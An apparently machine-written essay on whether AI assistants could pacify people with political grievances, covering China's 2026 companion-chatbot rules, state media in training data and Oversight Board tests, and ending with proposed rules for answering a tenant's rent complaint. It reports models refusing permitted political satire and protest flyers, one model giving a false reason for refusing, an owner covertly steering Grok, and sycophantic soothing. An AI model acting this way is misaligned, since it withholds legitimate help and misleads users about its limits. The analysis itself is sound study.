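People can also misjudge how many others share their grievance. The economist Timur Kuran uses this problem in *Now Out of Never* (1991) to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. He argues that people who oppose a government often pretend to support it, which he calls preference falsification, because they could lose their jobs or suffer worse for speaking out. Each person sees everyone else's apparent support and concludes that opposition would be hopeless. When a few people do speak out, others find it a little safer to join them, and a government that seemed secure can fall within weeks.

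In Kuran's account, hiding one's real opinion is also unpleasant. People weigh that discomfort against the danger of speaking out, and it is part of what eventually drives them to speak. An assistant could relieve the discomfort. Someone who tells it every evening what they really think of the government, and hears that they are understandably upset, may find it easier to keep pretending in public. Nobody else learns that they disagree, so people continue to underestimate the opposition. If Kuran's argument extends to this case, which he did not consider, comfort could keep people quiet without changing their opinion of the government.

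The relief might also have the opposite effect. Putting an opinion into words can make a person surer of it, and practising with an assistant may make it easier to tell a friend. An assistant could also correct people's estimates of how many others agree with them. If reliable figures exist, it could tell the tenant that hundreds of people in her city have complained about mould, which could lower her threshold more than encouragement would. In a country where the government can read the conversations, however, the government would learn what opinions people were hiding, while people would still not know what others were hiding.

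Kuran's theory also implies that an assistant that seems to have made a population content may only have helped people hide their opinions. If so, a single shock could set off mass protests that surprise both the government and the assistant's provider.

### One assistant and millions of friends

Friends have always soothed each other and often give bad advice about politics, but a single AI model advises millions of people, so it can make the same mistake with all of them.

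Suppose a million people with a grievance each consult a different friend, whose advice raises or lowers their chance of acting by 5 percentage points, at random. These effects mostly cancel out, so the total number of people who act would typically change by only about 50. If the same million people instead consult one assistant that lowers everyone's chance by 1 point, about 10,000 fewer people would act. The assistant distorts each person's decision less than a friend does, but it changes the total about 200 times as much.

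The difference can be even greater when people watch what others do. In the sturdy group of tenants, with two people at every threshold from 0 to 49, if friends make one tenant in each pair a step more cautious and the other a step bolder, all 100 still protest. If an assistant instead makes everyone one step more cautious, the lowest threshold becomes 1, so nobody is willing to go first and the protest never begins.

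Real friends are less independent than this, because they may read the same newspaper or attend the same church, and whole communities can discourage their members from complaining. Assistants aren't uniform either, because ordinary sycophancy pushes angry and resigned users in different directions. An assistant's errors all go in the same direction only when they come from a tendency that doesn't depend on the user's opinion, such as treating every damp wall as a ventilation problem.

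Competition between companies could reduce the risk if their models behave differently. At present, a few products dominate. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of American adults used ChatGPT and about a quarter used Gemini, its nearest rival. Models trained on similar text and rewarded for similar replies may also make similar errors, so switching products would not necessarily help.

A shared error is easier to find and correct than a million separate ones. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors can look for it by sending the same prompts repeatedly and checking whether the responses change. Auditors could send an assistant the tenant's complaint a thousand times and count how often it mentions the council or a tenants' union. If it hardly ever did, the company could fix this for everyone within days.

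## What do governments require of chatbots, and does it amount to pacification?

A government can order a company to change how its assistant answers millions of people. China's government controls what chatbots may write about politics, and since July 2026 it has also regulated how they treat people's emotions. The new rules restrict flattery and dependence, even though a government that wanted docile citizens would seem to have reason to encourage both.

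A chatbot is state-aligned if a government has shaped its political answers through law, training data or pressure on its maker. There is good evidence that such chatbots exist, including some made by American companies, but much less evidence that any government uses chatbots to soothe people out of acting on their grievances.

### China's rules for emotional chatbots

In April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and four other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services*, which took effect on July 15. The Measures cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication, and that offer the public in China continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research are exempt unless they involve that kind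 of interaction. The Measures would therefore cover a virtual friend that a tenant in China told about her son's cough every evening, but not a work assistant she asked to draft a complaint.

Many conversations fall between the two. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes a test proposed by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps draft China's technical standards. A conversation would count as emotional if it met two of three conditions: the system detects the user's emotions, what it detects affects its replies, and it answers in a structured, empathetic style. Most popular assistants could meet two when a user is upset. The final Measures give examples of emotional interaction, such as care and companionship, but no such test. According to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026),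 by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Measures probably don't apply to companies based abroad.

The Measures ban content that incites people to subvert the state, breaches "core socialist values" (an official list that includes patriotism and harmony) or incites "group confrontation". They don't define the last term, which could mean online feuds between men and women, or tenants organising against a landlord.

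The same article bans "excessively catering to users" in ways that make them emotionally dependent and damage their real relationships. It also bans psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their own interests. Companies may not aim to replace social contact, control users' minds or cause addiction. After every two hours of continuous use, they must remind users to watch the time, and they must let users leave as soon as they ask. They may not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18.

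The rule that looks most like pacification requires the company to promptly generate content that calms users experiencing extreme emotion and encourages them to seek help. If a user's life is in danger, or if they have suffered or face a major financial loss, the company must also help them and contact their guardian or emergency contact.

This rule probably began as suicide prevention. The draft that Singer and Sheehan describe required companies to prepare replies that comfort people in distress and direct them to professional help. It also required a human to take over the conversation if someone clearly raised self-harm, but the final version dropped that requirement.

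But the rule makes no exception for political anger. In 2022, after a corruption scandal at rural banks in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026, *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*). A depositor who told a companion chatbot about this today might well be furious and facing a major loss, so the company would have to calm her and contact someone on her behalf. The company could do both without the chatbot mentioning the bank or the officials.

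Companies must assess a service's safety and report to the provincial regulator before launch, and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. A major technical change or a possible risk to national security or the public interest also triggers an assessment. Fines for serious violations, or for refusing to correct a violation, run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), and up to 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. Large companies can easily afford these fines, but regulators can also order them to shut the service down.

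Some of China's largest companies dropped companion features from their assistants anyway. ByteDance and Alibaba discontinued them in Doubao and Qianwen on the day the Measures took effect, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). Tencent had removed its own two weeks earlier. ByteDance gave Doubao's users three months to move their data to Maoxiang, another of its apps, and several other chatbots reported an influx of users. Many people therefore seem to have moved their attachment to a different product rather than given it up.

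### Why restrict flattery while demanding loyalty?

The two kinds of rule have different histories. The political bans resemble China's 2023 content rules for generative AI. The limits on dependence resemble the country's long campaign against children's addiction to the internet and video games, which includes strict limits on how long minors may play. Both can therefore appear in one document even if no one planned a single policy on citizens' emotions.

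Child protection is the best-supported explanation for the limits on dependence. Singer and Sheehan report that people in Chinese policy circles often cite a Florida teenager who killed himself after becoming attached to a character on Character.AI. *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua, cites a survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which more than 20% said they wanted to talk only to AI, not to real people. In 2025, before the Measures existed, Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the company behind a chat app called Zhumengdao over sexually suggestive content that harmed minors. But the ban on excessive catering protects adults too, so concern for children cannot be the whole explanation.

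Little evidence suggests that concern about birth rates was another motive, although people who are content with a virtual partner may be less likely to marry and have children. Neither the Measures nor Xinhua's report mentions births or marriage, and a government worried about birth rates would have more reason to ban virtual partners for adults than for children.

Concern for social stability might explain why the government sees no conflict between its rules against subversive content and its rules against flattery, since both can embolden dissidents. Under these rules, a companion chatbot talking to a user who is furious about politics must not incite confrontation or agree too eagerly, and it must calm the user if they are upset enough. The safest reply for the company is to offer plenty of sympathy without mentioning the cause of the anger, which is the selective agreement that pacification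 requires. Nobody has shown that the drafters intended this, and a chatbot could also comply by telling the user how to file an official complaint.

The government may also dislike a rival for its citizens' trust. Someone who confides in a private company's chatbot every night may come to trust it more than the evening news. The Measures give regulators a good deal of control over these services, since companies must register users and keep logs. But they also encourage companies to use such chatbots as companions for old people and to help look after children, so the government doesn't seem to object to attachment itself.

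Ordinary consumer protection and China's standard political controls explain most of the text. Enforcement could show whether concern for stability matters more than it appears to. If regulators punished companies whose chatbots flattered angry petitioners but ignored equally flattering replies to patriots, the ban on catering to users would be working as a political rule.

### Rules for every chatbot

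Ordinary assistants are still subject to political control even where the 2026 Measures exempt them. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies issued in July 2023, cover any service that generates text, pictures, sound or video for the public in China. They require companies and users to uphold core socialist values and forbid them to generate content that incites subversion, harms the country's image or undermines social stability.

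An engineer cannot easily test whether a model upholds socialist values, so several months after the 2023 rules, a standards committee called TC260 published a document on how to test training data and models' answers for illegal content. Singer and Sheehan consider such standards essential to making the rules work. A company has a strong incentive to train a model until it passes, and the simplest way may be to make it refuse any question near a forbidden subject. The 2023 rules amount to censorship with some required propaganda, but they don't require the model to be soothing.

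### State media in the training data

A government can also influence chatbots it doesn't regulate by publishing large amounts of text online that companies later train them on. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how this happens in six linked studies.

Researchers searched CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training language models, for passages that matched about 730,000 Chinese news articles the government had either scripted or selected for an official app. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a company that excluded those sites would still have trained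 on most of this material.

The second study tested whether commercial models had learned from such text. The researchers gave each model the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media, and the models completed 3% to 10% of the phrases correctly.

To test the effect on answers, the researchers trained an open model, Llama 2, on additional documents. After 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news on similar events had a weaker effect, and ordinary web pages had the weakest. The original model answered that China was an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China was a democracy. The researchers added these articles at the end of training, when they may have more influence, so the effect on a commercial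 model could be smaller.

The fourth study asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine raters, who did not know which answer was which, judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they picked the Chinese-language answer about half the time, as they would by chance. The fifth study found a similar pattern with questions people had asked online.

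The last study compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. GPT and Claude models answered about 134 questions per country in that language and in English, and another AI model judged which answer was more favourable to those in power. In countries with less press freedom, the answers in the local language tended to be more favourable than the English ones. In the freest countries, there was little difference or the English answers were slightly more favourable. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, by the same researchers, reports that the pattern persisted when they repeated the test with GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

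The comparison between countries is only a correlation, and people in countries with little press freedom might write more favourably about their governments for other reasons. The Llama 2 experiment makes the researchers' explanation more convincing because they controlled the training data. But they measured how favourable the answers were, not what readers did afterwards, and a more favourable description of the ruling party may have no effect on a tenant who is angry about a damp wall.

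Waight and colleagues believe this influence has so far been indirect and unintentional. Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, says in Clark and Kiderra's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* that the findings are not evidence that companies are trying to please governments, or that governments control the media with chatbots in mind. Now that governments know this influence works, they have a reason to use it deliberately.

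### Models that decline to criticise rulers

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested whether models are more reluctant to criticise governments that punish criticism. The Board rules on Meta's content decisions and is funded by Meta through an independent trust. In March 2026, the Board gave seven kinds of request to 10 models from six companies, including Meta. Each request concerned a leader, office, institution or government in one of 10 places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States do not. With five repetitions, the test produced 13,524 usable answers.

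The models refused 34% of requests for a critical protest flyer or satirical poem about the restrictive countries, compared with 14% for the others. They refused flyers, the request closer to collective action, more often than poems. After allowing for differences between models and between countries, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were about nine times higher for restrictive countries. The test covered only ten places, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 27.

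The Board sent its requests in English from Australia, where such flyers are legal. Gemini 3 Pro still cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy when it refused to criticise the Thai king. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes said that it could not make flyers against any political leader, but it made all five the Board requested about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. A user who believed that explanation would be wrong about what the model could do.

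Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the flyers or poems, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% for restrictive countries and 16% for the others. Companies have since released newer models. The large differences between models suggest that a company can avoid these refusals, although a model that writes anything about anyone may cause other problems.

The Board could not determine the cause. Taiwan has strong protections for free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate, so speech laws can't be the only explanation. Models may have learned to be careful with any subject that people often describe as sensitive.

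The answers about protest are more relevant to passivity. The Board required a yes or no answer to whether there were good reasons to join a protest against each government. Models that answered were more likely to answer no for the restrictive countries, although they were also less likely to recommend supporting those governments. Of the 232 answers that advised against protesting in restrictive countries, 57% mentioned risk, compared with 12% of the 145 for the other countries.

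Someone thinking of protesting in Saudi Arabia should hear about the danger, but a plain "no" doesn't separate that danger from whether the protest is justified. These answers are the clearest evidence that ordinary models discourage protest where governments repress it, and they do so by warning people rather than comforting them. Two DeepSeek models and Llama 4 Maverick account for most of this effect. Both models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, always answered that China's authorities should not face protests.

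### Russia's traditional values

Russia's first AI law calls for respect for "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", as Meduza's *Russia's State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026) reports. The law creates an official status for "sovereign" and "national" models. For a model to qualify, a Russian company must develop it, process requests and store data in Russia, and comply with Russian law and values. According to Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* (2026), an industry source believed that models from the state bank Sberbank and the technology company Yandex would meet the criteria.

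The values are vague. T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt* quotes a list from an earlier draft that included patriotism, service to the Fatherland and collectivism, but also human rights, mercy and justice. A company could use the list to defend almost any answer to a dissident, though a court might read it more narrowly. The obligations on developers of sovereign and national models begin on March 1, 2027, according to the Association of European Businesses' *Russia adopted its first AI law*, and the law does not yet set specific penalties. It is therefore too early to see how the law affects chatbots.

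Evidence about motive comes from military writing. Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that Russia's values campaign grew out of a security doctrine that treats citizens' values and identity as a battlefield, and traces it to the government's response to the protests of 2011–12. The social network VK had helped to spread those protests. If this is right, the government wants AI to help prevent unrest, but by making people loyal, and loyal people may be very active on the government's behalf.

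Russia also uses its control of internet infrastructure to limit foreign models, according to research that the University of Passau summarised in 2026. Another study in the same summary found that chatbots repeat the Kremlin's false claims mainly because reliable information on some subjects is scarce, and less because of foreign manipulation.

### Owners in democracies

A private owner can steer a chatbot too. In May 2025, Grok began raising claims about violence against white people in South Africa when users asked about other things. As Waight and colleagues note, xAI acknowledged that a change to Grok's response software had steered it towards a specific political topic. The company said the change was unauthorised.

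The episode shows how easily someone with access can change what a chatbot tells a whole country. Users noticed this clumsy change almost at once because the answers had nothing to do with their questions, but an instruction to be a little more reassuring about the government would be much harder to notice. Grok's claims were more likely to alarm people than to calm them, so they are evidence that a chatbot can be steered, but not that anyone has used one for pacification.

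Democratic governments may also put pressure on companies. In July 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy about companies that secretly train models to answer factual questions with "ideologically motivated distortions", as Calvert (2026) describes in *Chilling Political Dissent*. Such a policy could expose an owner who slanted a chatbot, but it could also lead companies to avoid answers that the current administration would call distorted. It would do little about selective soothing, because a reply can leave out the council without getting any fact wrong.

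### Do other laws cover political pacification?

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, shares several features with China's Measures. Singer and Sheehan report that it requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human, remind users to take breaks after prolonged use and refer people at risk of suicide to sources of help. Users can sue companies for damages. New York's companion chatbot law also requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and remind users that they are talking to a machine.

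Neither law deals with political pacification. A tenant who stayed at home because a chatbot had comforted her would struggle to show any damage, and she might not realise that the chatbot had influenced her. The reminders could help a little if they prompted her to go out and meet her neighbours.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A hidden instruction to steer angry tenants away from protest might meet the first two conditions. It is much less clear that missing a protest counts as significant harm, because the Act's explanatory text emphasises damage to health and finances. Ordinary sycophancy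 would probably fall outside the ban, since nobody set out to manipulate anyone.

The Act also classes as high-risk systems that are intended to influence elections or how people vote, which brings extra duties instead of a ban. This category could cover a chatbot built to lower turnout, but not one that keeps people away from a tenants' meeting.

The wording of China's ban on psychological manipulation resembles that of the European ban. A user could argue that giving up a justified complaint against the authorities was an unreasonable decision that harmed her own interests, but those same authorities would have to enforce the ban. Any law against political pacification has this problem, and officials with the power to decide that a chatbot has made people too passive could also decide that it has made them too active.

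Disclosure avoids some of this danger. The Oversight Board recommends that companies publish government requests that affect their models, and tell users when a legal restriction or government pressure has influenced an answer. A user who learned that Thai law had shaped a reply could check other sources. Disclosure would not help against influence through training data, because the company may not know which documents changed the answer.

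### Which methods have governments used?

A government that wants fewer protests can use several methods, and the evidence for each is very different.

| Method | What the chatbot does with a complaint about officials | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Censorship | Refuses to discuss it or to help people organise | China's rules require it for some content. Models elsewhere refuse more often to criticise repressive governments, for unknown reasons |
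| Propaganda | Defends the officials or the system | China requires models to uphold official values. State media in training data also make answers more favourable, apparently by accident |
| Distraction | Changes the subject | Researchers have documented it in Chinese government posts on social media, but not in chatbots |
| Soothing | Comforts the person and ignores the cause | China requires calming replies to very upset users, but no public evidence shows a political purpose |

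Censorship can be pacification even if it soothes nobody. China's bans on inciting subversion and group confrontation are openly meant to keep chatbots from encouraging certain kinds of political action, and they don't address the grievances behind it. To that extent, the government is steering assistants to keep people quiet. But the bans work by withholding help and encouragement, and a user who is refused knows that something is off limits and may become angrier.

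Soothing would leave no such sign, which is a reason to look for it carefully but not to assume it is happening. An official test that gave replies higher marks for making people less angry at officials would be good evidence of intent, as would an instruction to answer complaints about local government with a wellness script. Leaked emails provided that kind of evidence about the Chinese government's fabricated social media posts. No comparable evidence about soothing chatbots seems to have come to light.

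### Why authoritarian AI has limits

AI may give authoritarian rulers less control than they hope. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that any system for spotting dangerous people must either raise many false alarms or miss many real threats. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a threat to the government, and a system judges 99% of people correctly. If it scans a million people, it will catch 99 of the 100 threats but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Following up every alert would waste officials' time and create new grievances, while raising the threshold for an alert would miss more opponents.

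Their argument is about surveillance, but companies that must detect extreme emotion or subversive talk in conversations face a similar choice about how readily to intervene. A company that intervenes too readily would try to calm people who were only complaining about something like the weather, and some of them would get irritated and switch to another chatbot. But if it intervenes too rarely, it might miss a user who was about to organise a march.

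Repression also gives AI less to learn from, because people hide their opinions when they write. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes a summary of research on this "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". In an experiment using Chinese censorship data, AI censored less accurately where there had already been more censorship and repression. The drop in accuracy was larger during crises, when people reveal what they really think.

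Chatbots can only soothe people about grievances that people tell them. China's companion services must register their users and keep logs, and the privacy rules allow companies to share conversations where another law requires it. Someone who worries about who might read the logs could talk about her son's cough and never mention the officials. The government's rules would then keep people from raising the political grievances that a chatbot might soothe, although many people tell chatbots a great deal without thinking about who can read it.

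People also find ways around automated controls. In November 2022, after nearly three years of strict Covid restrictions, protesters in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper, so there were no forbidden words to censor. Within weeks the government lifted most of the restrictions, though it also detained some protesters.

*AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) questions the common assumption that AI helps autocracies more than democracies. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) points out that even rulers who can see everything need people to carry out their orders, and those people can disobey. This may be the best reason for a ruler to want chatbots that soothe citizens, because the police don't have to arrest people who stay home instead of protesting. But police officers and soldiers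 use chatbots too, and a sycophantic one might reinforce an officer's doubts about his orders.

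## How should an assistant answer someone with a political grievance?

Suppose the tenant with the mouldy flat gets a letter from her landlord saying that her rent will rise 18% in eight weeks, from 900 to 1,062 a month. All 40 households in the building have received the same letter. At a quarter to midnight she tells an assistant that she can't sleep, that the landlord has never fixed the mould, and that the council lets him do as he likes.

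Suppose also that landlords in her city must give twelve weeks' notice of a rent increase. Tenants have 28 days from the letter to challenge the new rent at a tribunal, alone or jointly. Next month the council will vote on whether to cap increases at 5% a year.

### Four replies

The assistant could offer only comfort, telling her that anyone would be furious, that she has been coping with far too much, and that she should put the phone down, breathe slowly and try to sleep. She might well sleep better, but in the morning she would still not know that the landlord has given her four weeks too little notice, or that she has 28 days to challenge the rent increase.

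The assistant could instead agree with the tenant that the rent increase is illegal, that the landlord is a crook who has bribed the councillors, and that she should stop paying. She would probably feel surer of herself and readier to act, but she would be acting on bad information. The short notice may only delay the increase, and nothing she has described shows that anyone bribed the council. If she stops paying, the landlord may be able to evict her.

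Advice limited to private remedies is harder to fault, because someone checking it for flattery or false statements would find neither. The assistant could help her work out a budget, draft a polite request to phase in the increase, look for cheaper flats, and explain how to go to the tribunal on her own. This could be useful, and the tribunal might lower her rent. But the assistant would give the same advice if hers were the only flat affected. It would be ignoring the council and the other 39 households, both of which she mentioned.

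The best reply acknowledges her anger, checks the facts, and tells her what she can lawfully do alone and with others. It might start by saying that an increase like this, on top of the mould, would make most people angry. After looking up the city's rules, the assistant would tell her that the notice seems too short and ask her to check the date on the letter. It would say it has seen no evidence that the council favours her landlord, and mention that the vote on the cap is next month. She could write to the landlord or go to the tribunal by herself. With her neighbours, she could make a joint challenge, join a tenants' union or speak at the council meeting. The assistant would add that she doesn't have to do any of this tonight.

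That is a lot to read at midnight, and whatever comes first in any list has an advantage. For now, it might be enough to give her the deadline, include a sentence about the neighbours and offer to go through the options tomorrow. The assistant could also get the local rules wrong, and a confident mistake about the deadline could hurt her more than saying nothing. It should show where it found each rule, so that she or a housing adviser can check.

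### Warmth without deference

The reply should be warm towards the tenant without agreeing that the landlord controls the council. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) distinguish receptiveness from deference in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*. Receptiveness means showing that you have understood and considered another person's view, whether or not you share it, while deference means changing your judgement to match theirs. In their example, a user likes a poem that the model would otherwise consider bad. A receptive model that doesn't defer says it can see the poem's appeal but thinks it has important flaws. A model that defers without being receptive just says it likes the poem.

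Common tests of sycophancy can count receptiveness as sycophancy, because they treat validation and positive language as signs of it. Isley and colleagues examined replies telling Reddit users that they had behaved badly. Replies with higher sycophancy scores also tended to be more receptive (correlation 0.64). The researchers then had a model rewrite the human-written replies to make them more receptive. About 98% of the rewrites kept the original verdict, yet their sycophancy scores rose sharply. Chi and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring comfort and agreement separately. Training an assistant to do well on the common tests could make its replies colder without making them less deferential.

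People seem to like receptive disagreement. In one experiment, 200 participants compared the original replies with more receptive versions that kept the same verdict. On a seven-point scale, they rated the receptive versions 1.5 points higher when a person had written the original, but only 0.13 points higher when a model had. They also expected the Reddit user to be more likely to listen to the receptive version. The participants were reading about other people's quarrels, though, so it isn't clear that a furious tenant would take it well if an assistant told her she had no evidence against the council.

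Simply telling a model to be more receptive can make it defer more. Isley and colleagues largely avoided this by first anchoring the model to its independent judgement. An assistant could do the same for the tenant by working out what the rent rules and council records show before deciding how to tell her.

Receptiveness may do some harm in politics, because it partly involves putting things in more positive terms. This resembles reappraisal, which may reduce people's motivation to act slightly more than accepting their anger does. The reply with only private remedies could also score well on receptiveness and independence despite leaving out the neighbours, because the tenant never gave an opinion about joint challenges for the assistant to agree or disagree with.

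### What developers have promised

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave, and revised it on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. A midnight complaint about rent is a good example of such a situation.

Some of the new guidance supports the fuller reply. OpenAI now wants its models to strengthen people's ability to understand their situation, make decisions and act, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese news report comparing the new Model Spec with the previous version. OpenAI also wants models to encourage contact with other people where this fits the user's goals, but not to turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture.

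Models should approach questions objectively unless someone asks them to take a side, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports. They shouldn't guess which side the user would like to hear. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) notes that OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck.

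OpenAI made its most relevant promise earlier, in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, when it committed not to let anyone use its models for manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes" (OpenAI, 2025). This was one of several basic commitments that the company calls red lines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the newest version with the one just before it and found the red lines unchanged.

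The 2025 version also forbids a model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, and it counts concealing relevant facts or leaving out certain viewpoints as steering. This nearly bans selective agreement, but the rule is about the model's own agenda, and the tenant may have more to fear from the agenda of whoever wrote the system prompt.

In one example from the 2025 version, a company tells its customer service assistant that it can't give refunds and should use empathetic language when it turns down customers who complain. The company allows the assistant to share the first instruction but not the second, and in OpenAI's preferred answer the assistant obeys. This does little harm in a shop, but if a council gave its complaints assistant the same secret instruction, the tenant would have no way of knowing that the assistant had been told to soothe her. OpenAI generally forbids models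 to follow instructions quietly in a way that misleads the user, but makes an exception for instructions marked as confidential. The promise about civic participation might rule out the council's instruction, but OpenAI doesn't explain alongside it what would count as eroding participation.

Guidance written for people in distress could also lead an assistant to offer only comfort. In the 2025 version, OpenAI tells models that in conversations about mental health they should help the user feel heard "rather than focusing on “fixing” the problem". That is often wise when someone is grieving. A tenant who lies awake because of her rent may need to feel heard too, but a tribunal might also fix her problem. OpenAI also asks models to point people towards further help, which could include a tenants' union, although its examples are counsellors and crisis lines.

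Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude with OpenAI's reliance on rules. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude not to flatter people, to give balanced information on contested political questions, and to tell users what it can't help with even when it can't say why. If Claude told the tenant it couldn't help, she would at least know to look elsewhere.

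Neither this guidance nor the companies' work on sycophancy settles whether an assistant should mention other people with the same complaint, or whether a kind and accurate reply is flawed if it leaves out every public remedy. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to steer its training and system prompts away from sycophancy. On the day it revised the Spec, it updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to make it less flattering, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The update changed the model for people who were on the free and Go plans or not signed in, but not the main model on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans.

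In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic reports that when people asked Claude for personal guidance, it found sycophancy in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Research like this can help reduce flattery and undeserved agreement, but the reply that offers only private remedies contains neither.

### Six possible rules and some hard cases

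In another paper, *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland argue that AI should support public deliberation. They hold that a technology fails to respect people's autonomy if it distorts information they need, limits their options without their knowledge, or presses them towards a conclusion. More specific rules could apply this to grievances, though each has problems in some cases.

An assistant shouldn't offer comfort in place of information, though some users want exactly that. If the tenant writes that she just needs to complain and doesn't want advice, a lecture on tribunals would be tactless. But if she mentions that the letter came 27 days ago, tomorrow is her last chance to challenge the rent increase, and she may not know it. The assistant should mention the deadline in one sentence, even though she doesn't want advice. In general, it should volunteer information if the user would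 lose something by not hearing it now, and leave the rest until she wants it.

Where collective remedies exist, the assistant should mention them as readily as individual ones. This is easy when 40 households get the same letter, though it doesn't apply when a landlord has kept one tenant's deposit. It is hardest when a collective remedy is lawful but dangerous. In a country where the police harass people who organise, an assistant that suggested a tenants' meeting without mentioning the risk could get someone into serious trouble, especially if officials can read the conversation. But an assistant that never mentioned organising would help the government suppress it. The assistant could instead explain what the law allows and what has happened to people who organised, then leave the decision to the user.

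If the government has banned such groups, a rule about lawful remedies doesn't help. Under the 2025 Spec, OpenAI's models should also refuse to help with illicit behaviour. Dissidents may therefore get the least help in the countries where they need it most. It is hard to see how a rule could avoid this without requiring the assistant to decide which laws people should obey.

An assistant should give the same help with lawful action whatever its cause or target. If a neighbour wants to petition the council not to house refugees on his street, the assistant should tell him how to submit a petition and when the council meets, just as it would tell the tenant, though it can refuse to write abuse about refugees. It should also tell a landlord who opposes the proposed cap about the landlords' association. The assistant doesn't have to agree with them equally, since one of them may have the facts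 wrong. A petition against a data centre owned by the assistant's maker would be a particularly good test of this rule.

Assistants also shouldn't press people either to act or to stay quiet. Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the new Spec about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its own prediction as the user's decision. This is good advice for a single email, but an assistant that suggests waiting to every angry user will delay many complaints, and some users will never send theirs. With the tenant, the assistant could separate the insults in her email, which may weaken her case, from her demand for proper notice, which is sound whether or not she waits until morning.

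Some users ask the assistant to pressure them. The tenant might say she always loses her nerve and wants the assistant to make her go to Thursday's meeting. Encouraging her would then serve a goal she set herself, provided she can tell the assistant to stop.

An assistant should tell the user if a law or company policy limits what it can say about politics. In an example from the 2025 Spec, a developer allows only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The model should say that it can't answer in miles, then give the distance in kilometres. Similarly, an assistant could say that it can't discuss protests here, then explain how to contact the council. OpenAI promised to be open about significant changes to ChatGPT's behaviour, including those it makes because of local laws, but it only encourages outside developers to do the same.

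A problem arises when a government forbids the company to admit that a restriction exists. The assistant could still decline to answer without inventing another reason. Even where disclosure is allowed, it isn't enough on its own. Enríquez and colleagues point out that a manipulative system could be fully transparent about how it works and still undermine deliberation.

An assistant should refuse secret instructions to discourage political participation. A clear example would be a council telling its complaints assistant to persuade tenants that the vote on the cap was already decided. A landlord who limits his assistant to repairs and payments is a harder case. He has no more duty to advertise the tenants' union than a shop has to recommend its rivals, and tenants know whose assistant it is. But if a tenant asks whether she can challenge the increase, the assistant should say that it can't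 advise on this and that she can ask elsewhere. It shouldn't tell her that she has no options, or comfort her until she drops the question. The rule should be stricter for a council, because residents have a right to influence its decisions and can't easily take their complaint to another council.

### Would these rules push people into politics?

A rule against pacifying people could become a bias towards mobilising them. If a company rewarded its assistant for every mention of a tenants' union, training would soon produce one that answered even minor household questions with calls to organise. The risk is serious because Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots can substantially increase the number of people who sign a petition, while the evidence that calming people reduces political action is weak. In the 2025 Spec's example of this fault, a user asks whether it is all right to celebrate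 Independence Day, and the bad answer dwells on critical reflection and activism.

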